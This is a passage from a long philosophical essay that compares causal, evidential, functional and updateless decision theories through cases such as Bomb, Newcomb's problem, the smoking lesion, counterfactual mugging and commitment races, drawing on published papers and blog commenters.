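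If the agent who sees the bomb could be the one inside the prediction, Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her. Even a follower of CDT might then take Left, since a simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to plant the bomb or leave it out. To test this, suppose she cares about what happens to the real person even if she is simulated. Let r be her credence, or degree of belief, that she is real. We can ignore the predictor's errors for now.

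Suppose she expects the real person to take Right if there is a bomb. If she is real, Left costs D and Right costs $100. If she is simulated, Left costs the real person nothing, while Right makes the real person find a bomb and pay $100 to avoid it. So Right costs $100 either way, and Left costs r × D on average. Left is better if r is below $100 ÷ D, which is 1 in 100,000 when D is $10 million.

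The threshold is much higher if she expects the real person to take Left even when it holds a bomb. In that case, a simulated agent who takes Right causes the real person's death. On average, Right costs r × $100 + (1 − r) × D and Left still costs r × D, so Left is better if r is below D ÷ (2D − 100), which is just over one half.

One commenter on MacAskill's post says that, given the probabilities in the case, the agent is almost certainly a simulation, but this is true only if she would take Left. Suppose the predictor runs his procedure a trillion trillion times, each time simulating an agent who reads the bomb note. If the agents would take Left, on average only one real agent reads the note, so r is about one in a trillion trillion. If they would take Right, almost every real agent reads it too, so r is about one half. This way of setting r follows a rule that Cooper and colleagues call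 Generalised Thirding and trace to a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Under this rule, an agent's credence that she is in a given position is proportional to how often, on average, her policy would put her there.

| What she is sure she will do | Her credence that she is real | Average cost of Left | Average cost of Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| take Left | one in a trillion trillion | far less than a cent | about $10 million |
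| take Right | about one half | about $5 million | about $100 |

An agent who is sure which box she will take finds that box better, so she has no reason to change her mind. The thought that she might be simulated therefore can't persuade her to take Left if she expects to take Right.

The possibility that she is simulated can also keep her taking Left when that is a bad policy, such as when the predictor errs once in 100 forecasts. A follower of CDT who is sure she will take Left then gives herself only a 1 in 101 chance of being real. Including the predictor's errors, she expects Left to cost about $198,000 and Right about $9.8 million. Right looks so costly because she is probably simulated and expects the real person to take Left even if there is a bomb. By the same calculation, she would keep taking Left until the error rate reached about one in three.

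This happens because she treats the other agent's choice as fixed, although both follow the same policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies similar problems, in which a single agent with an imperfect memory has trouble coordinating with herself at other times. It proves that a policy is stable under causal reasoning and Generalised Thirding exactly when it meets a standard set of conditions for a maximum. The best policy always meets these conditions, but worse ones can too.

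*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a similar result about UDT, for settings where the agent has no memory. ("SIA" is another name for Generalised Thirding.) Every policy that UDT would choose is stable in this sense, but so are some policies it would reject. Dai's original rule had the same weakness, but his repaired version compares whole policies, so the agent doesn't need to estimate the chance that she is simulated.

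### If the simulation isn't conscious

Adelstein has heard defenders of FDT reply that the agent might be simulated, which he finds bizarre. He argues that he is conscious and that we can stipulate the simulation is not, so he knows he isn't the simulation. His credence that he is real would then be 1, and a follower of CDT with that credence takes Right.

One of his readers answers that imagining how someone thinks is a crude way of simulating them. Someone could read Adelstein's blog and imagine his reasoning to predict his choice in Newcomb's problem. The imagined Adelstein would insist that he is conscious and therefore not a simulation. He would be wrong, and by taking both boxes he would cost the real Adelstein the million.

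This shows that an accurate model of Adelstein would make the same argument he does, but not that the real Adelstein is unsure whether he is conscious. His experience may give him evidence that an unconscious model lacks, even if the model produces the same words. A commenter on MacAskill's post suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would have to be conscious too. That would rule out Adelstein's stipulation, but it would make a theory of choice depend on a large claim about consciousness.

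The reply also fails if the predictor never ran a simulation. A commenter on the 2025 post imagines a predictor who forecast the agent's choice by carefully analysing her brain. She then has little reason to doubt that she is the real agent, yet FDT still seems to recommend Left. UDT does too, as long as the bomb still depends on her policy in the same way. So the possibility that she is simulated can't be what makes Left the better policy. Another reader asked whether FDT requires this kind of reasoning, and a commenter replied that it doesn't.

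### Why a simulation would help

Adelstein also objects that decision theory generally assumes a self-interested agent. If he were the simulation, he would care about himself and not the real person, so he would have no reason to keep the bomb out of the real person's box. Taking Left achieves nothing for a completely selfish agent if she is simulated and kills her if she is real, so she should take Right if there is any chance that she is real.

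One reader accepts this point about selfish agents but adds that a simulation has nothing to lose by helping, because it will almost certainly end as soon as it makes its choice. Any goodwill towards the real person would then be reason enough to help. The reader also acknowledges that a simulation might refuse out of revenge if it resented being switched off.

In Bomb, how much goodwill she needs to justify taking Left depends on what she expects to do. If she is sure she will take Left, she needs to care about the real person only roughly a trillion-trillionth as much as she cares about herself. If she is sure she will take Right, she believes she has a 50% chance of being real, and she wouldn't accept that risk of burning to save someone else $100, even if she cared about the real person as much as herself.

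Another commenter on MacAskill's post traces the disagreement to the kinds of preference UDT allows. UDT's formula assigns a utility to the whole history of a world and doesn't mark which person in that history is "me". An agent's utility function can favour one particular person, such as the real agent, but a simulation with the same utility function will favour that person too. In effect, UDT makes an agent care about her copies. It cannot represent someone who just wants to avoid burning herself, whether she is the real agent or the simulation.

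The commenter thinks MacAskill's argument succeeds for people who are selfish in this sense, as humans plausibly are. That is a problem for UDT as a theory of how humans should choose. The commenter is less worried about using UDT to design AI systems, since there seems to be no good reason to give them such values.

Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left before she saw the bomb. The commenter answered that she didn't bind herself, so with her values it is rational for her to take Right. The other person agreed, and suggested that she could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies of her who have also seen it without having bound themselves. UDT would then recommend Right. The commenter saw nothing wrong with this, but noted that she would be trading her ordinary selfishness for a stranger kind, and might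 want to think for a long time first. Until then, the commenter didn't know how to argue her out of taking Right, except by showing that something is wrong with ordinary selfishness.

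## When does a prediction depend on the agent's procedure?

UDT recommends taking the box with the bomb only if a different policy would have led the predictor to make a different forecast. If he would have made the same forecast anyway, a policy of taking that box gains the agent nothing, and UDT recommends the other box.

A predictor can forecast an agent's choices accurately even if its forecasts don't depend on her policy. Suppose one predictor runs the agent's code, while another checks for a gene that makes most of its carriers take both boxes, and puts the million in box B only for people without the gene. Both may be right 99% of the time, so people who take only B end up far richer with either predictor. But if the agent's code returned "take only B", the first predictor would get that same output when it ran the code, while the second predictor's forecast would stay the same because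 her genes wouldn't change.

### A gene and a lesion

The gene reader makes Newcomb's problem very similar to the smoking lesion problem. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the lesion gives 99% of its carriers cancer, and 1% of other people get it too. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, smokers would average $11,000 and abstainers $990,000, the same averages as two-boxers and one-boxers. In both problems, something the agent's act can't affect determines whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take another $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent therefore can't both smoke and take only one box.

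A follower of FDT smokes, but takes only one box from the predictor. When she imagines smoking, she leaves her chance of cancer unchanged, so smoking is worth an extra $1,000. When she imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it. She treats the gene like the lesion, since neither models her reasoning, so she takes both boxes from the gene reader. If everyone reasoned this way, the gene would no longer predict who takes both boxes, and people without it would leave with $1,001,000.

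UDT's formula gives the same answer if the prior probability that she carries the gene doesn't depend on which policy she considers. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people don't involve copying their reasoning. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or he might paint a box in the agent's favourite colour. Followers of FDT would take both boxes in most such cases, but the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

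Several readers of his post reply that taking both boxes is right if the predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor leaves B empty for an English agent whatever she does, so taking only B would get her nothing. Armstrong adds that Scots who realise how the predictor works will take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. Demski accepts that followers of FDT may take both boxes more often than its supporters would like. He also suggests that the agent's choice could be linked to the choices of only some Scots. For example, a tenth of Scots might have heard a fairy tale as children that shaped both their choices and hers. Those Scots might have chosen differently if she had, though perhaps too few of them to change the forecast.

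Someone who accepts these replies, and so takes both boxes when the predictor reads a gene, can't defend one-boxing in other cases merely by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. One-boxers come out ahead by the same amount whether the predictor reads a gene or runs the agent's code.

### Casper's definition and Heighn's objection

Yudkowsky and Soares define logical dependence in terms of two physical systems "computing the same function". They allow for an imperfect match, as when a cosmic ray changes the answer on one of two calculators.

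Casper considers this too narrow. A predictor who has never seen the agent's code might observe how she behaves, guess what kind of code she runs, and predict her fairly well. Casper would say the prediction depends on her to the extent that it uses correlations no choice of source code could break. The gene reader fails this test, because a carrier could run code that takes only B, and he would still predict that she takes both. A predictor who runs her code passes, because if her code changed, he would run the new code.

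Heighn replies that the original definition already covers Casper's example. Suppose a predictor has watched the agent play 100 earlier games. If she took one box in more than half of them, he forecasts that she will do so again. He doesn't model her reasoning, but her earlier choices caused his forecast, and she made them with the same procedure she is using now. If the procedure returns "take only B", it returned that in the earlier games too, and B is full. Heighn adds, crediting Soares, that an agent who faces only this predictor can exploit him by taking one box just over half the time. The predictor then always fills B, and she averages nearly $1,000,500.

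Casper conceded that he had been criticising something closer to MacAskill's account of the definition than to the original. He still prefers his own definition for an agent who can change her strategy. He argues that after taking one box 100 times, she could take both in the 101st game, so she shouldn't treat the forecast as depending on what she does next. Heighn answers that neither definition would count the forecast as fully dependent in that case. That seems right, since a procedure that takes her record as an input can return a different choice in the 101st game without changing what it returned before.

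If a follower of UDT knows the predictor's rule, she can compare whole policies, including "take one box for the first 100 games and then take both", by adding up what she would win with each. She doesn't need either definition to do this.

### Two calculators

The original definition assumes there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. MacAskill doubts this. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so it gives 6,288 + 1,048 as −7,336. The calculator is computing the negative of the sum if the sign means what it means here, but the ordinary sum in another notation if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and that the algorithm each runs depends on how we read its display. FDT would then recommend one box or two depending on how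 we interpret the predictor's simulation.

The philosopher David Chalmers answers part of this objection with an account he developed to study the mind. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012) says that a physical system implements a computation if we can map its physical states onto the computation's formal states so that, whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the corresponding physical state reliably causes the next one.

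Chalmers was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who had claimed that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. A computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10^1,000 possible states. Each state must lead to the right successor, so the chance that an arbitrary object meets the conditions is less than one in 10^1,000 raised to the power 10^1,000. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers likewise answers the philosopher Hilary Putnam by insisting that causal relations among the physical states must mirror the formal relations.

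Chalmers accepts that a system implements many computations at once, none of which is *the* computation it performs, but he holds that whether it implements a given one is an objective matter. On this account, the two calculators differ in some computations but share one, under a mapping that pairs −7,336 on one display with 7,336 on the other. The agent only needs to know that she and the simulation share a computation in which her taking one box corresponds to its taking one box. A commenter on MacAskill's post imagines a simulation that answers in French. The agent can pair "deux boîtes" with "two boxes" without settling whether the programs are really the same.

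MacAskill also worries that a system may share too many computations with the rest of the world. If some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, imagining a different output from the algorithm would mean imagining a different economy. By Chalmers's odds, an accidental match with a complex procedure is extremely unlikely, but simple matches are easy to find, since every physical system implements the computation that has only one state. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, the philosopher Schweizer rejects Chalmers's view altogether, holding that a system implements a computation only because an observer ascribes one to it. If he is right, MacAskill's original objection still applies.

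This objection is mainly a problem for FDT. Dai's formula for UDT doesn't require deciding whether two programs are the same, because it also counts looser links between them. The foreign calculator is an easy case for UDT because anyone who knows what one display shows can work out what the other will show.

### A switch at an arbitrary point

MacAskill argues that FDT relies on a sharp distinction between predictors and other physical processes, and that no such distinction exists. Suppose a gene inclines people to take one box and also, by some physical process, fills box B. A follower of FDT takes both boxes. Now suppose a person looks at the gene and fills the box. MacAskill assumes that FDT would then recommend taking one box because the person is a predictor, and he finds it arbitrary that an intermediary should matter. He also imagines making the physical process gradually more complicated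 until it is a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

Vaniver denies that the intermediary matters. The agent's decision doesn't settle which gene she has, whether or not anyone reads the gene, so a follower of FDT takes both boxes in either case. Vaniver compares the gradual series to a traveller choosing between two hotels, who will switch at some point if one keeps lowering its price by tiny amounts. Demski points out that a follower of CDT also switches suddenly when a small change in probability tips the balance between two causal accounts of her situation.

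These comparisons help only if the values of the options change gradually. When the traveller switches hotels, the two are almost equally good, so the exact point at which she switches matters little. If logical dependence were all or nothing, a tiny change in a perfect predictor could change one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $999,000 better.

The jump disappears if the agent is unsure whether the forecast depends on her policy. Let p be the probability that the forecast always matches her policy, and suppose that otherwise it is fixed. Taking one box earns $1,000,000 × p − $1,000 more on average than taking both, so it is better when p is above 0.1%. The advice still switches at 0.1%, but the two options are equally good there. In UDT, p is the prior weight of the worlds in which the predictor responds to her policy. A follower of FDT can use p too, but MacAskill could ask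 what she is uncertain about if there is no fact about which algorithm the predictor runs.

### If a mathematical fact were false

Even if the predictor runs exactly the agent's program, the agent still has to imagine that the program returns something it doesn't. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching algorithm also ran into, which is that a false mathematical statement implies everything. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, the false supposition that the agent's procedure returns "take both" would imply that box B is empty, but also that it holds a million, or a round square.

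Schwarz also thinks such suppositions break the laws of probability. An agent who is certain of basic arithmetic should be certain of everything that follows from it, including what her procedure returns. She can't consistently keep that certainty while supposing that her procedure returns something else. He also asks whether a procedure that answered differently in one problem would answer differently in others. This question doesn't arise in UDT1.1, because the agent supposes a complete policy, which gives an answer for every observation.

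According to MacAskill, it is hard even to picture a world where 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336. The laws of nature rest on mathematics, so such a world might have no atoms and nothing of value.

Schwarz suggests supposing something possible instead, namely "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, though he favours CDT himself. "The agent's algorithm" can mean the particular function she actually uses, or whichever function she uses in the imagined situation. On the second reading, supposing that her algorithm returned "take only B" means supposing that she used an algorithm that does, which is possible. Kocurek thinks this is enough for FDT to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. The second reading also suits people, who seldom know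 which function describes their own reasoning.

It doesn't help an agent who is certain of her own code, as an AI system with access to its source code might be. Dai's agent starts with its source code S, so the objection applies to UDT as much as to FDT. For such agents, Kocurek surveys several theories of reasoning from impossible suppositions. In some, we rank impossible worlds by their similarity to ours, and in others we extend causal graphs to cover mathematical facts. Kocurek favours a third approach, which treats the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, but he grants that it isn't a complete theory.

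Demski thinks UDT needs no impossible suppositions when the problem is already written as a branching game for one player, because the game specifies what follows from every policy. The transparent boxes, Parfit's hitchhiker and Bomb can all be written this way. The need for impossible suppositions returns when an agent has only a description of the world and must work out what depends on her policy. Demski once argued that followers of CDT face this difficulty too, since physics is mathematics, but later withdrew the argument.

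### Twins who are only similar

An exact copy is the easiest case for logical dependence. Adelstein asks about harder cases, such as whether his brother's algorithm would be different if his own were, or whether Claude Opus 4.7's would be different if Claude Opus 4.6's were. Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full version of FDT needs a theory of "algorithmic similarity", though they think the classic problems don't require one.

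Sylvester Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that real agents are nearly always a hard case, because none of them could carry out UDT's full calculation. One might estimate expected utilities from random samples and another might use rules of thumb, so even two agents trying to follow UDT would run different programs. Their choices would be correlated, because both programs approximate the same ideal. But if one agent supposes that her own program returns a different choice, the other agent's program stays the same. A follower of FDT, or of the form of UDT that relies on such suppositions, therefore defects.

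She might hope that the two programs happen to be the same. Let p be the probability that they are, and suppose that the other agent's choice is fixed if they aren't. Cooperating is better if p is above 0.1% with the million-dollar payoffs used earlier, or above one third with the more ordinary payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Kollin thinks there are so many ways to approximate UDT that an exact match is too unlikely to help.

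He also considers an agent who reasons as if she were setting the output of the ideal theory from which both approximations derive. He isn't sure that her choice really has that effect. If it doesn't, she is only pretending that it does, and it is unclear why she shouldn't defect. A predictor who approximates the agent's own program is easier to deal with, because the forecast derives from what she actually runs.

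Kollin prefers to solve this with a form of UDT in which the agent treats her policy as evidence of what the other agent will do. Sufficiently similar agents then cooperate, provided they account for the correlation well enough. Adelstein thinks this turns FDT into EDT without updating and brings back the problem with the gene. If the agent learned that her procedure takes only B, she would expect to lack the gene and find B full, so she would take only B even when facing the gene reader. For the same reason, she would refuse to smoke in the lesion case.

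One could exclude the lesion by counting only correlations with other algorithms, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. Adelstein replies with a case in which the lesion is harmless in itself, but an algorithm checks who has it, then damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's decision to abstain is now evidence about that algorithm's output, but smoking still does her no harm.

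So requiring an exact match excludes nearly everyone the agent might want to cooperate with, but counting every correlation as dependence counts the gene as well. UDT has this difficulty as much as FDT does whenever the decision problem doesn't state how the other agent's choice depends on hers.

### Armstrong's pragmatic version

Armstrong's 2026 version of FDT doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. Instead, the agent looks for a match she can use, in four steps:

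1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. She searches for parts of the world that probably match her own decision process, meaning that they give corresponding outputs for corresponding inputs once she has relabelled both.
3. For each match, she finds her best policy on the assumption that choosing it also sets what the matching process does. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If it isn't, she assumes the world behaves as it did in step 1.
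4. She adopts the best policy she has found if it beats CDT's act, and otherwise follows CDT.

Relabelling the minus sign makes the two calculators match. The US economy is not a problem, because nobody has found a match with it that an agent could benefit from. The agent must also be able to carry out the policy. A stranded traveller may be unable to fake trustworthiness, but she might make herself willing to pay by dwelling on her gratitude to the driver.

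The agent tests for matches as a programmer or scientist would. If two programs have the same code, she checks for hardware faults and other differences between the machines. If their code differs, she gives them many inputs and tries to make them disagree. If someone claims to be a good predictor, she can run randomised trials to see whether he is relying on a superficial correlation. Such tests can distinguish a predictor who simulates her from one who reads her genes. If taking the second box carried a large enough fine, she would stop taking it and an accurate simulation of her would too, but her genes wouldn't change. She therefore takes one box when the predictor simulates her and both boxes when he reads her genes.

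Armstrong accepts that the advice can switch as predictors improve, and even switch back. His agent takes both boxes when the predictor relies on her nationality, and usually when the predictor is a person who is a good but limited judge of character. She takes one box when the predictor can simulate her. But if she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality.

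His approach also partly answers Kollin. Similar agents need to match only in whether they cooperate in the game at hand, and the agent can look for evidence of that. But two agents may agree in every test and still run different programs, so it remains unclear why one of them should assume that her choice determines the other's. Armstrong assumes this in his third step without defending it. A causal decision theorist could accept that the match is real and has passed every test, but deny that it gives the agent any control over what the other process does.

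## Who chooses the source code, by what theory and from how early a standpoint?

Casper's framing seems to avoid the dispute about logical dependence. If someone chooses an agent's source code before the game begins, that choice causes both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast, and a causal decision theorist can accept this without any new theory. Casper concludes that FDT is just CDT applied to the choice of which code to take into the game. But an agent already standing in front of the boxes didn't choose the code she is running. If she had, she would have needed some earlier code to choose it with.

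### It takes code to choose code

If we trace an agent's choices back far enough, we reach a decision procedure she never chose. It came from evolution and upbringing, or from a programmer. So it isn't obvious who is supposed to follow the advice to run the best code.

One possible answer is the designer of an AI system, who can choose its decision procedure before it meets any predictor. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, adopts this standpoint, judging theories only by whether an agent who wants to maximise utility would precommit to using them. He also considers how to train an updateless agent. He expects a system trained to maximise future reward to take both transparent boxes, and suggests that training it on the total reward from the whole episode would teach it to leave the $1,000. That seems too simple, because in any episode where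 the system sees that box B is full, taking both boxes still gives the higher total. The designer would have to compare whole policies over many episodes.

People can't rewrite their code, but they can form habits, such as keeping promises even when it leaves them worse off. Like any preparation, though, a habit doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor when she meets him.

Yudkowsky's correction to Casper suggests instead that the agent chooses only what her code returns. A chess program's code already determines its next move, but the program still has to compare positions, because that is how the code determines the move. An agent's deliberation is likewise her code running. This answer avoids the regress because it doesn't require an earlier chooser. But it loses the advantage of Casper's framing, because an agent who deliberates after the forecast doesn't cause it. She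 again needs logical dependence to explain why her conclusion matters to what is in the box.

### What CDT chooses on a Wednesday

To test Casper's claim, suppose a follower of CDT learns on Wednesday that she will play Newcomb's game twice on Friday, against two predictors who are each right 99% of the time. One made his forecast on Monday and could foresee any changes she might make to herself. The other will examine her on Thursday. She can rewrite her code on Wednesday.

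| Code she could adopt on Wednesday | Monday's predictor | Thursday's predictor | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| take both boxes in both games | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| take only B in Thursday's predictor's game | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| take only B in both games | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

Her choice of code will cause Thursday's forecast, so she wants code that takes only B in that game. Monday's predictor has already filled his box or left it empty. Whatever the chance that it is full, code that takes only B in Monday's game would earn her $1,000 less than code that takes both boxes. She therefore adopts the code in the middle row, although agents who adopt the bottom row's code average almost twice as much.

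If she had rewritten herself on the Sunday before either forecast, CDT would have recommended the bottom row. So the code CDT selects depends on the date of the rewriting, and the new code must keep track of that date to check whether each forecast came before or after it. Some decision theorists call the result "Son-of-CDT". It cooperates with copies made after the rewriting, but not with copies made before it, even if they have since rewritten themselves in exactly the same way.

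If a designer chooses the code, the choice still depends on the designer's own decision theory. Suppose Monday's predictor forecast which code a programmer would write on Wednesday. If the programmer follows CDT, she treats that forecast as fixed and writes the code in the middle row. If she follows FDT, she writes the code in the bottom row, but she has then used FDT to choose it. Casper's claim holds only if the designer chooses the code before any of the relevant forecasts or copying takes place.

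A follower of EDT would do better in this example. She would adopt the code in the bottom row on Wednesday, because adopting it would be evidence that Monday's predictor had foreseen it and filled the box. She would run into difficulties once she had seen what was in the box.

### Yudkowsky's earlier claim

Yudkowsky (2010) defends FDT's predecessor in *Timeless Decision Theory*. He claims that causal and evidential agents who could modify themselves would choose to imitate a follower of his theory "on a large class of problems". He needs that restriction because, as the Wednesday example shows, a causal agent would imitate such a follower only in problems where the forecast comes after the agent modifies itself.

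His main example for evidential agents is a problem he calls Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give each participant in a study one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and brings no such reward. Each participant then chooses an ice cream, and choosing vanilla earns $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

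When the ice cream arrives, a follower of EDT expects $900,000 if she chooses chocolate and $101,000 if she chooses vanilla, so she takes chocolate. Before she drinks the soda, binding herself to a flavour would give her no evidence about which soda she will get. She would therefore bind herself to vanilla, which is worth $501,000 at that point, against $500,000 for chocolate. Yudkowsky posed this problem and Newcomb's to four friends. Three would have taken only box B, and all four settled on vanilla, which at least shows that some people find it natural to take one box and choose vanilla.

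He also tries to use the value of binding oneself as an objection to the rival theories. He argues that an agent shouldn't want to pay to decide early if deciding late brings the same result. Newcomb's predictor foresees both kinds of agent equally well, so those who take only B get the million whether they decide early or late. A causal agent who would pay to commit beforehand, but would take both boxes if left to decide later, is therefore inconsistent over time.

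Yudkowsky himself gives the causal theorist's reply, which is that an agent who commits early causes the million to be there, while one who decides late merely receives it. On this view, the two decisions have different effects, so it isn't inconsistent to decide differently. Yudkowsky answers that we should judge decisions by the results agents experience. But causal theorists dispute exactly this, and he admits he hasn't yet argued for it.

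### How early is early enough?

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who chooses her code early will choose to pay, but one who has already seen the coin land heads will refuse. When she chooses matters for different reasons under the three theories. Suppose the predictor first forecasts what she would do on heads, then tosses the coin, and then tells her the result.

| When she chooses her code | Following CDT | Following EDT | Following UDT |
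|---|---|---|---|
| before the forecast | pay | pay | pay |
| after the forecast, before she learns the result | refuse | pay | pay |
| after she learns it was heads | refuse | refuse | pay |

Under CDT, she needs to choose while she can still affect the forecast. Under EDT, she needs to choose while she still doesn't know how the coin landed. Under UDT, it makes no difference when she chooses, because she always evaluates policies from the standpoint of her prior beliefs.

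She may never have held those beliefs. If she first hears of the predictor when he tells her that the coin landed heads, there was never a time when she knew the rules of his game but not the result. Casper describes an updateless agent as making the choices her past self would have agreed to commit to, if that past self had all the information she has now. Taken literally, that information includes the result, and her past self would tell her to refuse. She has to imagine instead a past self who knows the rules but not how the coin landed, and UDT has no general method for separating the two kinds of knowledge. Using a real past self wouldn't help much either, since few adults would want to live by the policies they would have chosen at six.

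The difficulty is greater with mathematical facts. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. Suppose the predictor asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd. If it is even, he gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had it been odd. Let h be the agent's probability that the digit is odd. With a perfect predictor, paying gains her 10,000 × (1 − h) − 100h dollars on average, which is positive when h is below about 99%.

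Suppose she has an unreliable program that gets such digits right 95% of the time, with each run independent of the others. After one run returns "odd", she is 95% sure the digit is odd, and a policy of paying has an expected value of $405. After a second run also returns "odd", she is about 99.7% sure, and the policy's expected value is -$72. So code chosen after the first run pays, while code chosen after the second refuses. Someone who tells her to use her prior must also say how much arithmetic it should contain. If it contains all of arithmetic, she will never pay in this version of the problem. If it contains none, it is hard to see how she could calculate what any policy is worth.

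### What should an agent learn before she commits?

Soto thinks these cases reveal a basic trade-off. If the agent learns the digit and lets her acts depend on it, she can use it wherever it helps, but she will no longer act on the policy that looked best before she learned it. He argues that she can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, she has updated, and if it doesn't, she is being updateless. He and Demski built a model of an agent that gradually learns logical facts, but they left open exactly what she should update on.

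The trade-off is most dangerous when agents deal with each other. In the game of Chicken, each of two players can be aggressive or yield. Suppose that if only one is aggressive, she gets 10 and the player who yields gets 2, and that if both are aggressive, each loses 100. A player known to wait and respond will get 2, because the other will be aggressive and she will then yield. If she instead commits to aggression immediately, she gets 10 against anyone who waits and loses 100 against anyone who has also committed.

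Let c be her probability that the other player has already committed. Committing is worth 10 − 110c on average, which is better than 2 if c is below about 7%. If two strangers each put c at 5%, each expects to average 4.5 by committing, so both commit and both lose 100, even though each chose the best policy by her own prior. Each also had a reason to stop thinking about the other, since she might have discovered that the other had committed and then felt forced to yield. Decision theorists call this a commitment race.

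In a comment on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because she responds to new facts as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this description but thinks the problem remains, because the agent must still decide in advance which of her acts should depend on which facts, and she may decide badly if her prior is poor. Agents with different priors may also decide differently and so fail to coordinate.

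Another commenter proposes that an agent ignore what she has observed when she ranks policies, but always use what she has calculated. This rule never discourages her from thinking, and she still pays in the ordinary counterfactual mugging. In the version with pi, she refuses to pay once she knows the digit, a loss the commenter is willing to accept. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between observation and calculation. He also doubts that other agents would all give up the advantage of committing before they calculate.

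A third commenter suggests punishing bullies. If an agent learns that the other player is always aggressive, she should be aggressive often enough that he does worse than if he had cooperated. Suppose he could have had 6 by cooperating. With the payoffs above, he averages 10 − 110s if she is aggressive with probability s, so any s above about 4% is enough. If he foresees this response, he has no reason to adopt an always-aggressive procedure. Soto points out that the bully might have adopted a policy of resisting exactly this kind of punishment. Whether punishing him is worthwhile therefore depends again on what she expects of other agents.

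### Dai's doubts

By the time he wrote *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai was no longer sure that the theory was "even on the right track", and he listed problems that had led him to see it mainly as a source of new puzzles. One revives the objection that nobody chooses their own code. UDT assumes that an agent can read her source code and reason about it mathematically, but people can't, and Dai doesn't know how they should work out which other agents' choices are logically linked to theirs.

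He also lists selfish values, which UDT can't represent but people seem to have. Such values change with the standpoint, even if the probabilities don't. Someone about to be copied may care equally about the two people who will wake up, and would choose code that treats them alike. Once awake, each may care only about herself and want different code.

In another of his puzzles, a population of mostly UDT agents includes a few CDT agents. Nobody can tell which are which, and the agents meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 used earlier, suppose 90% are UDT agents who cooperate with everyone and 10% are CDT agents who defect. The UDT agents average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the CDT agents average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7.

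If the UDT agents' choices are linked, they do better by cooperating than by defecting as long as they make up more than a third of the population. If they all defected, everyone would get 1. But Dai asks what it means that the CDT agents do even better than the UDT agents.

Suppose a designer is about to add one agent to this population. If her choice has no bearing on the other agents' code, she should write code that defects, because it will average 3.7 instead of 2.7. If every designer reasons this way, all their agents will defect and get 1. The designers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma too. A designer who follows CDT writes code that defects, while one who follows UDT and thinks the other designers reason as she does writes code that cooperates. These two designers can agree that a designer should choose the best code but disagree about which code is best, for the same reason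 their agents would disagree about which act is best.

### Predictors who punish a theory

In another comment on Soto's essay, Dai suggests asking whether an agent who could adopt any decision theory would keep the one she has. An agent who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging fails this test, because before the coin toss she would choose to become someone who pays. Another commenter replies that philosophers already call a theory "self-recommending" if it counts itself among the theories one may use.

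No theory can pass this test in every situation. Casper imagines "mind police" who inspect agents and destroy any that use a particular decision theory. If the police target FDT, an FDT agent would do better to adopt another theory before meeting them, and the same is true of a CDT agent if they target CDT. Even an agent that switches theories whenever it helps could meet police who destroy agents that can switch.

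Which theory is safest therefore depends on whom the agent is likely to meet. Suppose an agent values her life at $10 million and can't change her code. Running FDT instead of CDT gains her $979,000 on average each time she plays Newcomb's game with a 99% accurate predictor. If the only danger is police who destroy followers of FDT, FDT is still better as long as she expects to play at least eleven such games for each encounter with them. If police who destroy followers of CDT are equally common, the two dangers cancel out and FDT is better however few games she plays.

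A defender of FDT can object that the mind police are unfair because, like Yudkowsky's Alpha, they respond to how an agent decides rather than to what she does or would do. But a predictor can leave a theory's followers worse off even if it responds only to what they would do.

### A driver who strands travellers

Suppose a driver looks for people who would pay to be rescued from the desert. When he finds one, he secretly sabotages her car, then drives up and offers her a lift in return for payment in town. He leaves alone anyone he expects to refuse to pay once she reaches town. An honest driver works the same road and helps people who have broken down by chance, but only if he expects them to pay. Both drivers' predictions are right 99% of the time, they charge the same fare, and a traveller can't tell them apart. As before, being left in the desert is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

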